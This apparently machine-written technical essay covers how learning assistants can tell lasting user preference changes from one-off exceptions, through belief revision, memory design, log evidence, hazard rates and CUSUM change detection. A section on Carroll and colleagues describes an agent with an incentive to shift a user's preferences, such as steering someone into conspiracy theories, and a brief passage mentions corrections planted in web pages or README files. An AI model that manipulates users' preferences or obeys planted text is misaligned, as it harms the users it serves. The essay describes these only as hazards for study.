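# Telling lasting preference changes from one-off exceptions in agents that learn from their users

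## What a correction can mean and why the reading matters

Many AI assistants now adapt to their users. Some keep notes about a user and reread them in later conversations. Others change because a developer keeps training the underlying model on what its users write. Either way, the agent (an AI system that carries out tasks for someone) learns a good deal from corrections, which are anything a user says or does that shows the agent should have acted differently. Users rarely explain why they are making a correction.

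Suppose a user has wanted detailed explanations for months, and the agent has noted this. The agent writes another one, and the user replies "keep it short". That reply could mean at least five things.

The user may have started a new job and no longer need detailed answers. That is a lasting change, a shift in what the user wants that will hold in future interactions until something changes it again. Or the user may be reading on a phone between two meetings and like detail as much as ever. The message is then an exception, a departure from a standing preference that applies only in one case or one kind of context. The message could also be an error, a correction that does not express what the user wants, because the user typed it into the wrong window or the agent took a joke literally. The agent's note may have been wrong from the start, if the user never liked the long answers but put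 up with them until today. Finally, someone other than the user may have planted the message in a web page or a file that the agent was reading.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) work through almost the same case in *CAPTURE*. Their agent has recorded a preference for detailed technical explanations, and in the sixth week a sentence appears asking for short summaries with no code. The user may have moved into management, or may want brevity in standups and depth in design reviews. The sentence may also be sarcasm after a long answer, or an attacker may have hidden it in a README file. Hossain et al. point out that all four possibilities produce the same evidence within a single turn.

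People also have trouble telling a lasting preference from a one-off exception. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) had annotators judge whether an agent should store information, use it only for the moment, check it against an outside source or ask the user about it. Two annotators agreed on 97% of 140 scenarios written for the study, while a different pair agreed on 74% of 35 items from real chat logs. Agreement was probably higher on the invented scenarios because they contain cues that real users leave out.

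Corrections don't have to be sentences, either. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences about how an agent behaves, such as when it should ask for confirmation. Users seldom state these preferences outright and mostly reveal them by reacting to something the agent has just done. Suppose the agent sends a message too early and the user complains. The same complaint could mean that the user wants to confirm every such message from then on, or only messages to family, leaving work messages to the agent.

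### "I have changed" and "you misjudged me"

Two of the five readings are easy to confuse because in both the agent's note is wrong today. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished them in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), a chapter in Peter Gärdenfors's collection *Belief Revision*. Updating brings beliefs up to date after the world has changed, while revising incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same.

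An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* shows that revising and updating beliefs lead to different conclusions. You know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells you that there is a book on it, you revise your beliefs and conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells you instead that a book has been put there since, you update your beliefs, and the magazine may still be there too.

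The two readings differ in how the agent should treat its past evidence. If the user has changed, the months of accepted long answers are still good evidence of what the user wanted then, and the agent needs to work out when that evidence stopped applying. If the agent misjudged the user, the user merely tolerated the long answers, and the agent also needs to recheck anything else it inferred from the user's silence, such as a taste for worked examples.

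Katsuno and Mendelzon also proposed attaching a time to each belief, which in theory distinguishes an update from a revision. "Wanted long answers in March" and "wants short answers in June" do not contradict each other. An update keeps the March entry, while a revision removes it.

The agent still can't tell from this which operation to apply. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern trace the main differences between revision and update to assumptions made before the new information arrives. Revision assumes that the truth of statements describing the world cannot change over time. Update allows it to change, and in its standard form always attributes a surprising observation to a recent change. So an agent that replaces its note with whatever the user said last assumes that users change, while one that pools the whole history with equal weight assumes that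 they don't. Both make these assumptions without having learned from "keep it short" whether the user has changed.

The classical rules for revision also require accepting every new sentence, which suits neither errors nor exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later variants that relax this requirement. Semi-revision lets an agent reject the input altogether, as it should when the user makes a slip. Selective revision lets it accept a weaker part of the input, so that "wants short answers" becomes "wanted a short answer this time".

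| Reading of "keep it short" | Was the old note right? | What should happen to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | Yes, until the change | Replace it from that time on |
| Exception | Yes, and it still is | Keep it, and perhaps record where it does not apply |
| Error | Yes, and it still is | Leave it alone |
| Agent wrong from the start | No | Replace it and re-examine what the agent inferred from it |
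| Planted text | Yes, and it still is | Leave it alone and distrust the source |

Current systems only partly make these distinctions. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the help page for its chatbot's memory, tells users that they can report remembered information as "incorrect or outdated", so the same instruction covers both revision and update. A separate option, "Don't mention this again", reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting its source.

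Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *HabitusMem* that systems that overwrite or delete old entries lose the distinction between a preference that changed and one the user withdrew. Their own system labels each claim about the user as active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted at the user's request. It has no label for a claim that was never true. The system rewrites its memory from the raw history whenever the history or the request changes, so a misreading can disappear at the next rewrite, but the system doesn't mark the other conclusions based on it.

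### What to do now and what to learn for later

A correction calls for two decisions, and the first, whether to comply, is usually easy. The agent should normally give the short answer the user asked for. That is right whether the user has changed, today is an exception, or the agent had the preference wrong all along. If the message was a slip, the user gets one answer that is too short and can ask for more. The obvious case for not complying is text planted by someone other than the user, though a planted request for brevity does far less damage than a planted request to send someone a file.

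The second decision is what the agent should carry into later conversations, and here the different readings lead to different answers. Lu and colleagues give the example of a user choosing a gift for a friend. The agent should help to buy it, but the purchase reveals little about the user's own taste.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that separates lasting rules from one-off instructions. The user's current instructions take precedence over any rule the system learned earlier. A background process decides whether a correction should become a lasting rule and where that rule applies. It does not store instructions that belong to one task, and feedback whose meaning or scope remains unclear does not become an active rule.

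The benchmark by Li, Yao and Zheng makes the same distinction. "I always prefer dark mode" should persist, while "Use APA for this report" should not affect an unrelated report, even if the agent followed it faithfully the first time. When the case for storing something and the case for a weaker response are evenly balanced, their policy prefers the weaker response, because a wrong entry can distort later behaviour while an unnecessary question is visible to the user. They assume that the wrong entry does more harm, but did not measure this. The policy seems a sensible default for a single ambiguous message, but if applied for too long, it would leave a user whose preference has changed repeating the same request.

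### Learning through notes and learning through weights

The harm from a mistaken decision depends partly on where the agent keeps what it learns. The more common arrangement is a written memory. A model goes through a conversation and records what seems worth keeping about the user, and some or all of that text is included in the agent's input in later sessions.

ChatGPT works broadly this way. It maintains a summary that users can inspect, correct or delete, while an older version keeps a list of individual items. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes OpenAI as saying that these saved memories often became stale and could contradict one another. OpenAI names staying current over time as one of its three aims for memory.

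The main advantage of written memory is that someone can read it and undo it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent named Eko that learns entirely by writing notes to itself and loses a skill when the written technique for it is deleted. If an agent wrongly notes that a user prefers short answers, someone can fix the error by deleting that line.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that models overgeneralise when they keep rewriting their own notes, and that small errors compound because each rewrite starts from the last one. In one comparison, agents that rewrote their notes in place reached 43.2% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for agents that kept the raw records. The tests covered problem-solving, not user preferences, but turning an exception into a general rule over several rewrites would be the same kind of failure.

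An agent can record a preference correctly and still fail to follow it. In a diagnostic by Zhou and colleagues, coding agents with a standard memory system violated 57.5% of the applicable preference checks. If an agent keeps writing long answers after a correction, an auditor has to check whether it missed the change or recorded it but failed to act on it.

The other way to learn is to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) does this using only the user's next message. The method adds that message to the conversation and measures how it changes the probability the model gives each word (or word fragment) of its original answer. Training then makes a word less likely if the message lowered its probability, and more likely if the message raised it. When a user asks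 for a more formal version of an email, the probability of words such as "Hey" and "Quick" drops, and training moves the model towards formal language for later work emails.

If a user always wants formal emails, the method is right to learn that preference from a correction. But a user who wanted one formal email for one client triggers the same kind of update, because the method has no step for determining how long the request should hold. How far the change spreads depends on how the model generalises. The method does cope with real reversals. When a simulated user's preference flipped to its opposite after 250 interactions, the model quickly unlearned the old behaviour. But that experiment tested a lasting change, so an agent that treats every correction as lasting would also do well on it.

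A mistaken preference is also harder to correct in a model's weights than in a text memory, where the line recording it can be deleted. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that changing a single fact inside a model risks side effects on its other abilities, and that one set of weights usually serves millions of users with different preferences.

The two approaches can be combined. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) have a model write hypotheses about the user, each with a confidence score from 1 to 5, and then train the model using those hypotheses. They found that repeatedly revising a single record can carry early mistakes forward and let recent observations overwrite older preferences that still hold. Their method draws hypotheses separately from several stretches of the history and compares them before producing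 a final record. It beat training on the raw history in eight of nine comparisons, while a running summary did worse than the raw history in six.

### False alarms and detection delay

For example, a user might object to 5% of long answers before a lasting change in preference and 60% after it. The change point is the moment the rate changes. The agent can't observe it directly. It sees only a series of long answers and whether the user objected to each one.

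Both rates are illustrative, but rates of 0% and 100% would be unrealistic. A user who is content with long answers still objects now and then, because of a slip, a lack of time or an answer that really was too long. Someone who has come to prefer short answers still lets many long ones pass without comment. The example also counts only interactions in which the agent gives a long answer. An agent that switches to short answers after the first complaint stops collecting this kind of evidence and has to watch for requests for more detail instead.

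An agent in this position can fail in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, deciding that a lasting change has happened when none has, or it can recognise a real change late. Detection delay is the number of interactions between a real change and the agent's recognising it. If the agent rewrites its note at the first objection, the delay will be short, but it will soon discard a correct note, because even a user who has not changed objects to one long answer in twenty. Waiting for a long run of objections makes false alarms rare, but a user who has changed will get many unwanted long answers in the meantime. With the same evidence and the same method of weighing it, reducing one kind of failure generally increases the other. The right balance depends on how often preferences change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which draws on a million real user engagement events, classed 77% of preference trajectories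 as reinforced over time.

Hossain and colleagues measured the trade-off on synthetic conversations. A memory that favours recent statements had the shortest lag of the systems they compared, at 2.8, but it also admitted 41.2% of the jokes, typos and weak hints that should have changed nothing. Their own system, which also weighs the earlier history, had a lag of 3.4 and admitted 8.9%. Slowness alone gave little protection, as a fixed summary of the user had a lag of 7.2 and still admitted 25.4%.

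## What counts as evidence and how often preferences change

An agent's conversation log has no labels marking the user's objections. To find out whether a user's objection rate has risen from 5% to 60%, the agent or its developer first has to list the occasions in the log when the user could have objected and note what the user did each time.

### Turning a log into countable evidence

For the long-answer example, each entry needs the time, what the agent did, the situation and the user's response. "Keep it short" is an explicit correction. A user who deletes half of the agent's draft before sending it has also corrected the agent, by editing. A thumbs-down is a rating. A user who reads a long answer and moves on to the next question has apparently accepted it.

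*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit feedback, such as ratings and corrections, from implicit feedback, which a system infers from behaviour such as clicks and skips. It also separates feedback, which evaluates something the agent has already done, from prompts, which tell the agent what to do in advance. If a user writes "Explain this in two sentences" before the agent has answered, that is a prompt rather than an objection to a long answer. Repeated requests like this could still point to the same change in preference as complaints would, so they belong in the log under their own heading.

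An agent can't calculate how often a user objects to long answers unless it also records the ones the user accepts. Someone who objects to three long answers has an objection rate of 5% if they received 60 and 60% if they received five. An agent that stores only objections would have three on record in either case and couldn't tell the two users apart.

Hossain and colleagues' CAPTURE system uses a small language model to turn each event (a user's message, a retrieved document or a tool's output) into a record with six fields: claim, direction, scope, timescale, confidence and provenance. If a user writes "keep code reviews short from now on", the claim concerns the length of answers, the direction is shorter, the scope is code reviews, the timescale is permanent, and the provenance is the user's message. Confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its interpretation is to be correct.

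Roughly seven in ten events contain no preference, so the training rewards the model for reporting none in those events. On held-out data, the model found 84% of the preferences present, and 88% of those it reported were correct detections. It got the direction right 91% of the time, the scope 82% and the timescale 79%.

The timescale field would help most in telling a lasting change from an exception, but the model gets it wrong most often. People find it hard too. Three annotators labelled 720 events from the same benchmark, and Hossain and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.78 on whether a claim was authentic, 0.74 on scope and 0.71 on timescale. Even a correct timescale entry records only how the user framed the request, and a request like "keep it short" includes no wording about how long it applies.

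The seven in ten events without a preference are still needed to calculate how often a user objects. "Thanks, now what about the budget?" expresses no preference about length, but after a long answer it counts as an acceptance. An agent therefore needs to log its long answers as well as the extracted preferences, or it can't calculate what share of them the user objected to. Extraction errors also distort the rates. If the extractor catches 84% of objections, a user who objects to 60% of long answers will seem to object to about 50%.

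### Evidence that never reaches the log

Most users give no explicit feedback. Sharma and colleagues cite WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from about a million ChatGPT conversations, in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback. Much of that was as vague as "wrong". The figure counts conversations rather than answers and includes both satisfied and dissatisfied users, so it isn't an objection rate. But it suggests that an objection rate of 60% is optimistic if the agent counts only explicit complaints. To get near that rate, the agent would probably also have to count edits, repeated requests and other implicit signs. If a user's preference changes but they complain about only one long answer in ten, the change is much harder to detect.

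Whether users object also depends on the interface. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of conversational agents and identified four kinds of barriers to giving feedback: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built an interface meant to lower these barriers, and 20 participants gave more frequent and better feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT. A redesign that makes objecting easier can therefore raise the objection rate for every user on the same day, even though nobody's preferences have changed, so the log should record which version of the interface each user saw.

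Users sometimes give good evidence that a preference has changed without mentioning the preference. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but never says so. The benchmark consists of simulated cases like this, and people can often infer the new preference. Three annotators saw the user's old preference and what the user had said about the life event, then chose the new preference from five options. Their majority choice matched the intended answer on 87% of 60 items, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

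A search of the log can easily miss such evidence. When Li, Paranjape and colleagues searched by keyword, they retrieved the conversation about the life event less often than a random draw would have. A message about a promotion shares few words with a question about how to structure an argument. A system like CAPTURE might also classify the message as an event without preference content. Hossain and colleagues exclude unexpressed changes from their definition of a genuine update, so they measure how well an agent follows its user only on changes that the user voices.

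Adapting to a preference also removes evidence about it. Once an agent has switched to short answers, it has to rely on requests for more detail to discover a mistake. Most users don't volunteer feedback, so a wrong note about a preference can survive for months while the user appears to accept every answer.

Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem in a study with 40 participants. Each participant held four to six sessions over two to three weeks with a fixed assistant that had no memory of them. The researchers then replayed the same histories to every system they compared, so none of those systems had shaped the evidence. After each session, participants labelled the extracted preferences as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. They never saw the preferences the extractor missed, so the labels can't be used to count them.

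A deployed agent can't stay neutral, since its purpose is to adapt, but it could occasionally show the user what it would have written without its notes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 participants compare answers written with and without stored information about them, using queries from their own ChatGPT histories. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. An ordinary log would not contain this evidence, because the user would have seen only one answer. The researchers had picked queries where memory made a large difference, so the near tie doesn't describe everyday use. Comparing answers also takes effort, which limits how often an agent can ask users to do it.

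### Changes the agent helped to cause

So far the agent has been an observer, and a clumsy one. It may also be the reason the user changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent acting over time. In the usual version, one fixed reward function scores everything the agent does. Their version adds a variable θ for the user's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and gives each state its own reward function. The situation s and the cognitive state θ then evolve together according to

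T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where a is the agent's action and the primes mark the next step. Because a appears in this formula, what the user wants next can depend on what the agent does now. The hazard rate (the probability, before looking at the evidence, that a change happens at a given interaction) is then not a fixed property of the user. Two agents with different habits could face different hazard rates with the same person.

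Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He values the first one the agent shows him at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. An agent that maximises the sum of the values Bob assigns at each step will show him conspiracy theories whenever more than two steps remain. A change detector would correctly report a lasting change, and the agent would update its note accurately, even though the original Bob would have objected to the whole process.

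Always serving the user's original preferences isn't safe either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, and it serves them forever, it will keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They compared eight ways to define an agent's goal when its user can change. Each one either encouraged influence that users might not want or was so cautious that inaction was often the only acceptable behaviour.

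These constructed examples show what an agent might have an incentive to do, not how often assistants change their users. The stakes are low for answer length, where someone who receives short answers for half a year may simply get used to them. Still, an auditor could check for such an effect if the log included the agent's own behaviour. CAPTURE's provenance field records the channel through which a claim arrived, but not what led the user to hold it. A preference change that follows months of one-sided behaviour by the agent deserves more suspicion than one that follows a new job.

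### How often people contradict themselves

Even with a complete log, some apparent changes would be noise, because people asked the same question twice often give different answers. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had users rate the same movies more than once. The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between ratings, ranged from 0.557 to 0.8156. If no rating moved by more than one star, between 31% and 67% of ratings changed. The order of the movies and the time of rating also affected the noise.

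*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides newer evidence from judgments of chatbot answers. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

It is very unlikely that a third of the participants' preferences changed for good in three days. Random error could explain the disagreement even if no preferences changed. If each judgment independently had a 20% chance of being wrong, the two judgments would agree 68% of the time, because both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. This estimate is rough, since participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the disagreements may have been ties, and ten people are a small sample.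 But it shows roughly how weak a single mild preference is as evidence.

People seem to be more consistent when they judge something other than their own taste, though the evidence is limited. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they repeated ratings after a substantial delay, with the order of the responses reversed, no rating moved by more than one point. Changes within that limit could still add up to as much noise as Amatriain and colleagues found in movie ratings.

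None of these figures can directly replace the 5% rate at which a user whose preference hasn't changed objects to long answers. A participant comparing two answers in a study has to make a choice, while a user mildly annoyed by a long answer can scroll past it. Noise that would flip a choice in a study may therefore produce no objection in a real conversation.

### How often preferences change

The best direct measurement of preference change comes from the human study behind HorizonBench. Li, Paranjape and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, on topics such as food, daily rhythms and risk, using a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the following survey, they reported whether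 the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were underway. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of these events, 17.5% met this criterion (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average.

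The result depends heavily on the three-point threshold, as the table shows. The last column is a rough estimate of what noise alone might produce. It uses the highest error measured by Amatriain and colleagues, rescaled from a five-star scale to a seven-point one, and assumes that noise is normally distributed and independent across the six ratings.

| Smallest move that counts | Events in which two to five of six preferences moved | Rough share expected from noise alone |
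|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 88% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 39% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2% |
| 4 points | 6.6% | under 0.1% |

A one-point move clearly means nothing on its own, and noise could account for most of the two-point results. Noise is a much less plausible explanation for the whole three-point figure. But the 2% may well be too low, because real ratings probably contain more large jumps than a normal distribution does, and a bad mood could shift all six answers together.

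A better check would compare these ratings with those of people whose planned event fell through. The researchers asked about cancelled and delayed events but left them out of this estimate. Without that comparison, the 17.5% shows how often preferences changed around the time of an event, but not how many of those changes the event caused.

The study also can't establish how many of the changes lasted, because its estimate uses only the ratings from two weeks later. A person who comes home from a retreat loving early mornings may lose interest by the end of the month. The dataset tracks event-related preferences in later surveys, which could be used to check whether the changes lasted. The participants weren't typical either, since almost all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

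The 17.5% is a rate per event, not per interaction, and it applies to a group of six preferences, so it has to be converted into a hazard rate. In the events that counted, an average of 2.61 of the six preferences moved, so the chance that a given preference moved in this way was about 17.5% × 2.61/6, or 7.6%. If the user receives 50 long answers in the two weeks between surveys, the hazard rate is about 0.15% per answer, or one in 660.

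This is probably too high for a preference such as answer length, since participants had chosen the six preferences they thought the event might affect. But the calculation leaves out events in which only one preference changed, or all six. It also spreads the risk of change evenly over the two weeks, although much of it presumably comes with the event. If a user mentions a new job, the agent has reason to raise its hazard rate for a while, even before the user objects to anything.

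Book ratings offer a different kind of evidence because they record what people did over time without a researcher asking about change. Kim, Shah and Wang (2026), in *Not Yet in the Profile*, looked at how often Amazon users give a low rating to a genre they usually rate highly. For their tests, they define such a rating as three stars or fewer in a genre where the user has at least two earlier ratings averaging four or more. These made up 6.3% of all ratings, and after 64% of them, the user gave the same genre four stars or more within the next ten interactions.

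Some of the other 36% may also have been one-off exceptions. Even after a high rating, users gave the genre another high rating within ten interactions only 78% of the time, and the remaining 22% may just have been reading something else. The chance of a return was therefore 14 percentage points lower after a low rating than after a high one, and this difference is a better guide to lasting change than the 36%. Applying it to the 6.3% of ratings that were low in this sense suggests that about 0.9% of all ratings, or one in 110, marked a lasting change.

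That figure is also unreliable. Users who give a low rating may have liked the genre less to begin with, which would inflate the figure. A user who has lost interest in a genre may still enjoy one book out of ten, which would hide the change. Some of the low ratings reflect a narrower preference. Kim and colleagues give the example of a fantasy fan who gives three stars to a fantasy drawing guide, five to a fantasy novel and then three to another drawing guide. The fan still likes fantasy but is less keen on drawing guides.

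The 6.3% can't be compared directly with the 5% in the long-answer example, because its denominator includes every rating, even those for genres the user had never liked. Among ratings for liked genres alone, the share of low ratings must be higher than 6.3%. Some of those low ratings come from users whose preferences have changed, and others from users who still like the genre but read a bad book.

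It is also uncertain whether a new interest will last. In the movie-tagging data that Kim and colleagues examined, 23% of tags were new to the user, and 63% of those appeared again later. On community question-answering sites, 12% of questions were in a community new to the user, and users returned to 55% of those communities. A first use is therefore some evidence of a lasting interest, but a large minority of first uses were not repeated.

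Users also differ. Kim and colleagues sampled 833 people with at least two unexpectedly low book ratings each. Among the middle half, the share of low ratings followed by a return to the genre ranged from 50% to 80%. With so few ratings per person, chance accounts for part of that spread, so this result doesn't yet justify giving every user a separate hazard rate.

The closest figure for chatbot conversations comes from the benchmark by Li, Yao and Zheng. They sampled 10,000 rows from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and 40 user messages passed their privacy, safety and quality checks. A coordinator noted one thing from each message that an agent might remember, and annotators judged how the agent should treat it 30 days later. After excluding four unsupported items, they classed 21 of the remaining 36 as temporary, seven as worth keeping, six as needing a check against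 an outside source, and two as needing a question to the user.

This supports a cautious default, since most of the things an agent might have remembered didn't belong in its long-term memory. But the seven items don't give a hazard rate for preference changes. Annotators saw single messages with no history, so an item could be worth keeping because it stated a stable fact about the user, even if nothing had changed. The sample is also so small that a 95% interval for the share worth keeping runs from about 10% to 35%.

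The two rough hazard rates, one in 660 and one in 110, differ by a factor of six, and they come from surveys and book ratings rather than conversations about answer length. A developer would do better to test an agent with a range of hazard rates, from one in 100 to one in 1,000, than to trust either number.

The objection rate before a change is easier to obtain from the agent's own log. Most users' preferences are stable most of the time, so the developer can count objections to long answers over a period with no apparent change and use that rate in place of the 5%. The 60% rate after a change is harder to replace, because measuring it requires a group of users who are known to have changed and an agent that kept giving them long answers.

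## Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Once an agent has logged how a user responded to each long answer, it needs a rule for deciding when the objections amount to a lasting change. The simplest rules look only at the latest response. Shewhart's control charts, an early factory quality-control tool, raise an alarm as soon as one measurement falls outside fixed limits. If a user either objects or doesn't, an agent following such a rule would rewrite the note at the first complaint. Ignoring earlier measurements can also make small changes slow to detect, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) note in *Quickest Change Detection*.

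In 1954 Ewan Page proposed adding up the evidence over time instead. His method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), is still one of the most widely used ways to detect a change as data arrive.

### Scoring each response

CUSUM scores each response by its log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the response's probability after a change divided by its probability before. In the running example, the user's objection rate rises from 5% to 60%. An objection is therefore 12 times as probable after the change, and it scores ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48. The probability of an acceptance falls from 95% to 40%, so an acceptance scores ln(0.40/0.95) = −0.87. It takes about three acceptances to cancel one objection.

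Page's rule keeps a running total W of these scores and never lets it fall below zero:

W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + score of response n), with W(0) = 0

The agent raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. With h = ln 200 = 5.30, a short series of long answers might go like this:

| Long answer | User's response | W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objects | 2.48 |
| 2 | Accepts | 1.62 |
| 3 | Accepts | 0.75 |
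| 4 | Accepts | 0 |
| 5 | Objects | 2.48 |
| 6 | Objects | 4.97 |
| 7 | Accepts | 4.10 |
| 8 | Objects | 6.59 (alarm) |

The three acceptances after the first objection would have taken the total just below zero, so the rule sets it to zero and that objection has no further effect. Two objections in a row leave the total just short of the threshold, and a third takes it to 7.45 and raises the alarm.

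Without the reset, a long period with no change in preference would delay detection of a later change. The score averages −0.70 per answer before a change, so a plain sum would be about −70 after 100 long answers. Even with an average score of +1.14 after the change, the sum would need about 61 more answers just to return to zero.

The reset also has a statistical justification. The agent doesn't know when the change happened, if it did, so it could add up the scores from every possible starting point and keep the largest total. *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* (Baron and Malov, 2025) gives an equivalent formula, in which W is the plain sum minus the lowest value that sum has reached so far. Page's rule produces the same number while storing only one value. It resets W to zero when no past starting point has any evidence in its favour.

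### How often it is wrong and how long it takes

The average run length is the mean number of interactions before a false alarm when nothing has changed. For CUSUM with threshold h, it is at least e^h, whatever the two distributions are, so a threshold of ln 200 guarantees an average of at least 200 long answers before a false alarm.

The actual average run length in the running example is much higher, at about 1,470 interactions. We can calculate this average because W takes only a limited set of values, so we can write one equation for each value and solve them together. Each equation sets the expected wait for an alarm equal to one interaction, plus 5% of the expected wait after an objection and 95% of the expected wait after an acceptance. Replacing 5% and 95% with 60% and 40% gives the mean detection delay, which is about 5.4 interactions if W is zero when the change happens.

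The derivation of the guarantee shows why it is so far below the actual figure. It divides the log into stretches that start with W at zero and end when W returns to zero or raises an alarm. An acceptance while W is at zero is a stretch of one interaction. Any series of responses that raises an alarm has a total score of at least ln 200, so it is at least 200 times as probable after a change as before it. The probabilities of all such series can't add up to more than 1 after a change, so they can't add up to more than 1/200 before it. Before a change, then, each stretch has at most a 1/200 chance of ending in an alarm, and a false alarm takes at least 200 stretches on average. The guarantee counts each stretch as one interaction, the shortest it can be, which gives an average run length of at least 200.

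Each step of that argument underestimates the time between false alarms. The bound uses a ratio of 200, but three objections in a row are 12³ = 1,728 times as probable after a change, because the last objection carries W well past the threshold. This overshoot makes false alarms about 3.5 times rarer than the bound allows. Even after a change, only 56% of stretches end in an alarm (most of the rest are single acceptances), which makes false alarms rarer by another factor of 1.8. Stretches also last 1.18 interactions on average when nothing has changed. Altogether, one stretch in 1,243 ends in a false alarm, so the average time between false alarms is 1,243 × 1.18, or about 1,470 interactions.

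The usual approximation for the delay is h/D, where D is the average score per response after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it gives 5.30/1.14, or 4.6 interactions. Overshoot adds about 1.3 interactions, because W moves in jumps and ends on average 1.47 above the threshold. The resets shorten the delay by about 0.6 interactions, because acceptances that arrive while W is at zero can't lower it further.

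CUSUM is attractive because, under these formulas, raising the threshold by 1 multiplies the guaranteed run length by 2.7 but adds only about 0.9 interactions to the approximate delay.

### What the optimality proof covers

To call a rule optimal, one has to choose a measure of delay. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its worst case. For every possible change point, and every history of responses before it, work out the mean delay, then take the largest. In symbols, the delay of a rule that raises its alarm at time T is

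sup over ν of ess sup E_ν[(T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X_ν]

where ν is the last interaction before the change, X₁ to X_ν are the responses up to then, (T − ν)⁺ counts an alarm before the change as zero delay, and "ess sup" means the largest value over histories that can actually occur. The aim is to make this as small as possible among rules whose average run length is at least some chosen number.

For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves W at zero, since any positive total is already closer to the threshold. The mean delay of 5.4 interactions is therefore also its worst case by Lorden's measure. Lorden showed that CUSUM gets close to the best possible delay as the required run length grows. As Veeravalli and Banerjee recount, Moustakides later proved that it achieves the best possible delay at any required run length. In the running example, no other rule with an average run length of at least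 1,470 can have a worst-case mean delay below 5.4.

The proof assumes that responses are independent and that the rates before and after the change are known. User corrections break both assumptions. A user in a hurry may object to every long answer one afternoon and to none the next day. Suppose the overall objection rate is 5%, but the chance of an objection right after another one is 30%. The chance that the user objects to three given long answers in a row then rises from one in 8,000 to one in 222.

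If the developer can describe the dependence, CUSUM can allow for it. Each score then compares the response's probability after a change with its probability before one, both calculated given all earlier responses. If an objection that follows another has a 30% chance before a change and 60% after it, the second objection scores only ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the bound on run length still holds for this version, and that under further conditions its detection delay approaches the best possible as the threshold rises. But it is hard to learn how one person's objections cluster from a log that contains few of them.

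A wrong estimate of the objection rate before the change can make false alarms much more frequent. If a contented user objects to 10% of long answers and the agent assumes 5%, the average run length before a false alarm drops from about 1,470 to about 210.

CUSUM's model also assumes that the rate changes once and stays changed. This assumption matters even more for telling lasting changes from exceptions, and the rule doesn't test whether the change lasts. Baron and Malov point out that the highest value W has reached is also the natural test statistic for a transient change, in which the data return to the original distribution after an unknown time. Three objections during one busy afternoon raise the same alarm as three objections after a permanent change of job. The alarm is evidence that the rate has risen, but the agent needs other evidence to decide how long the rise will last.

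Researchers also disagree about whether Lorden's measure is the right one. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, find it too pessimistic and prefer a measure by Moshe Pollak, which averages over the histories before the change instead of taking the worst one. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, had already answered earlier versions of this criticism, arguing that the measures make different assumptions about how changes arise. Pollak's assumes that the timing of the change doesn't depend on the observations, while Lorden's allows the observations to trigger it.

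Lorden's assumption seems safer for an agent. A user may come to prefer short answers because the last ten were long, and Carroll and colleagues' model includes this kind of influence. The two measures give the same number for CUSUM, so the choice between them matters only when comparing CUSUM with other rules. Moustakides warns that if a simulation places the change at a time unrelated to the simulated responses, the comparison favours rules that depend on that independence.

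### Adding up every possible change point

CUSUM keeps only the starting point with the most evidence. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic adds up the evidence for all of them. It works with the likelihood ratio Λ itself, not its logarithm:

R(n) = (1 + R(n−1)) × Λ(n), with R(0) = 0

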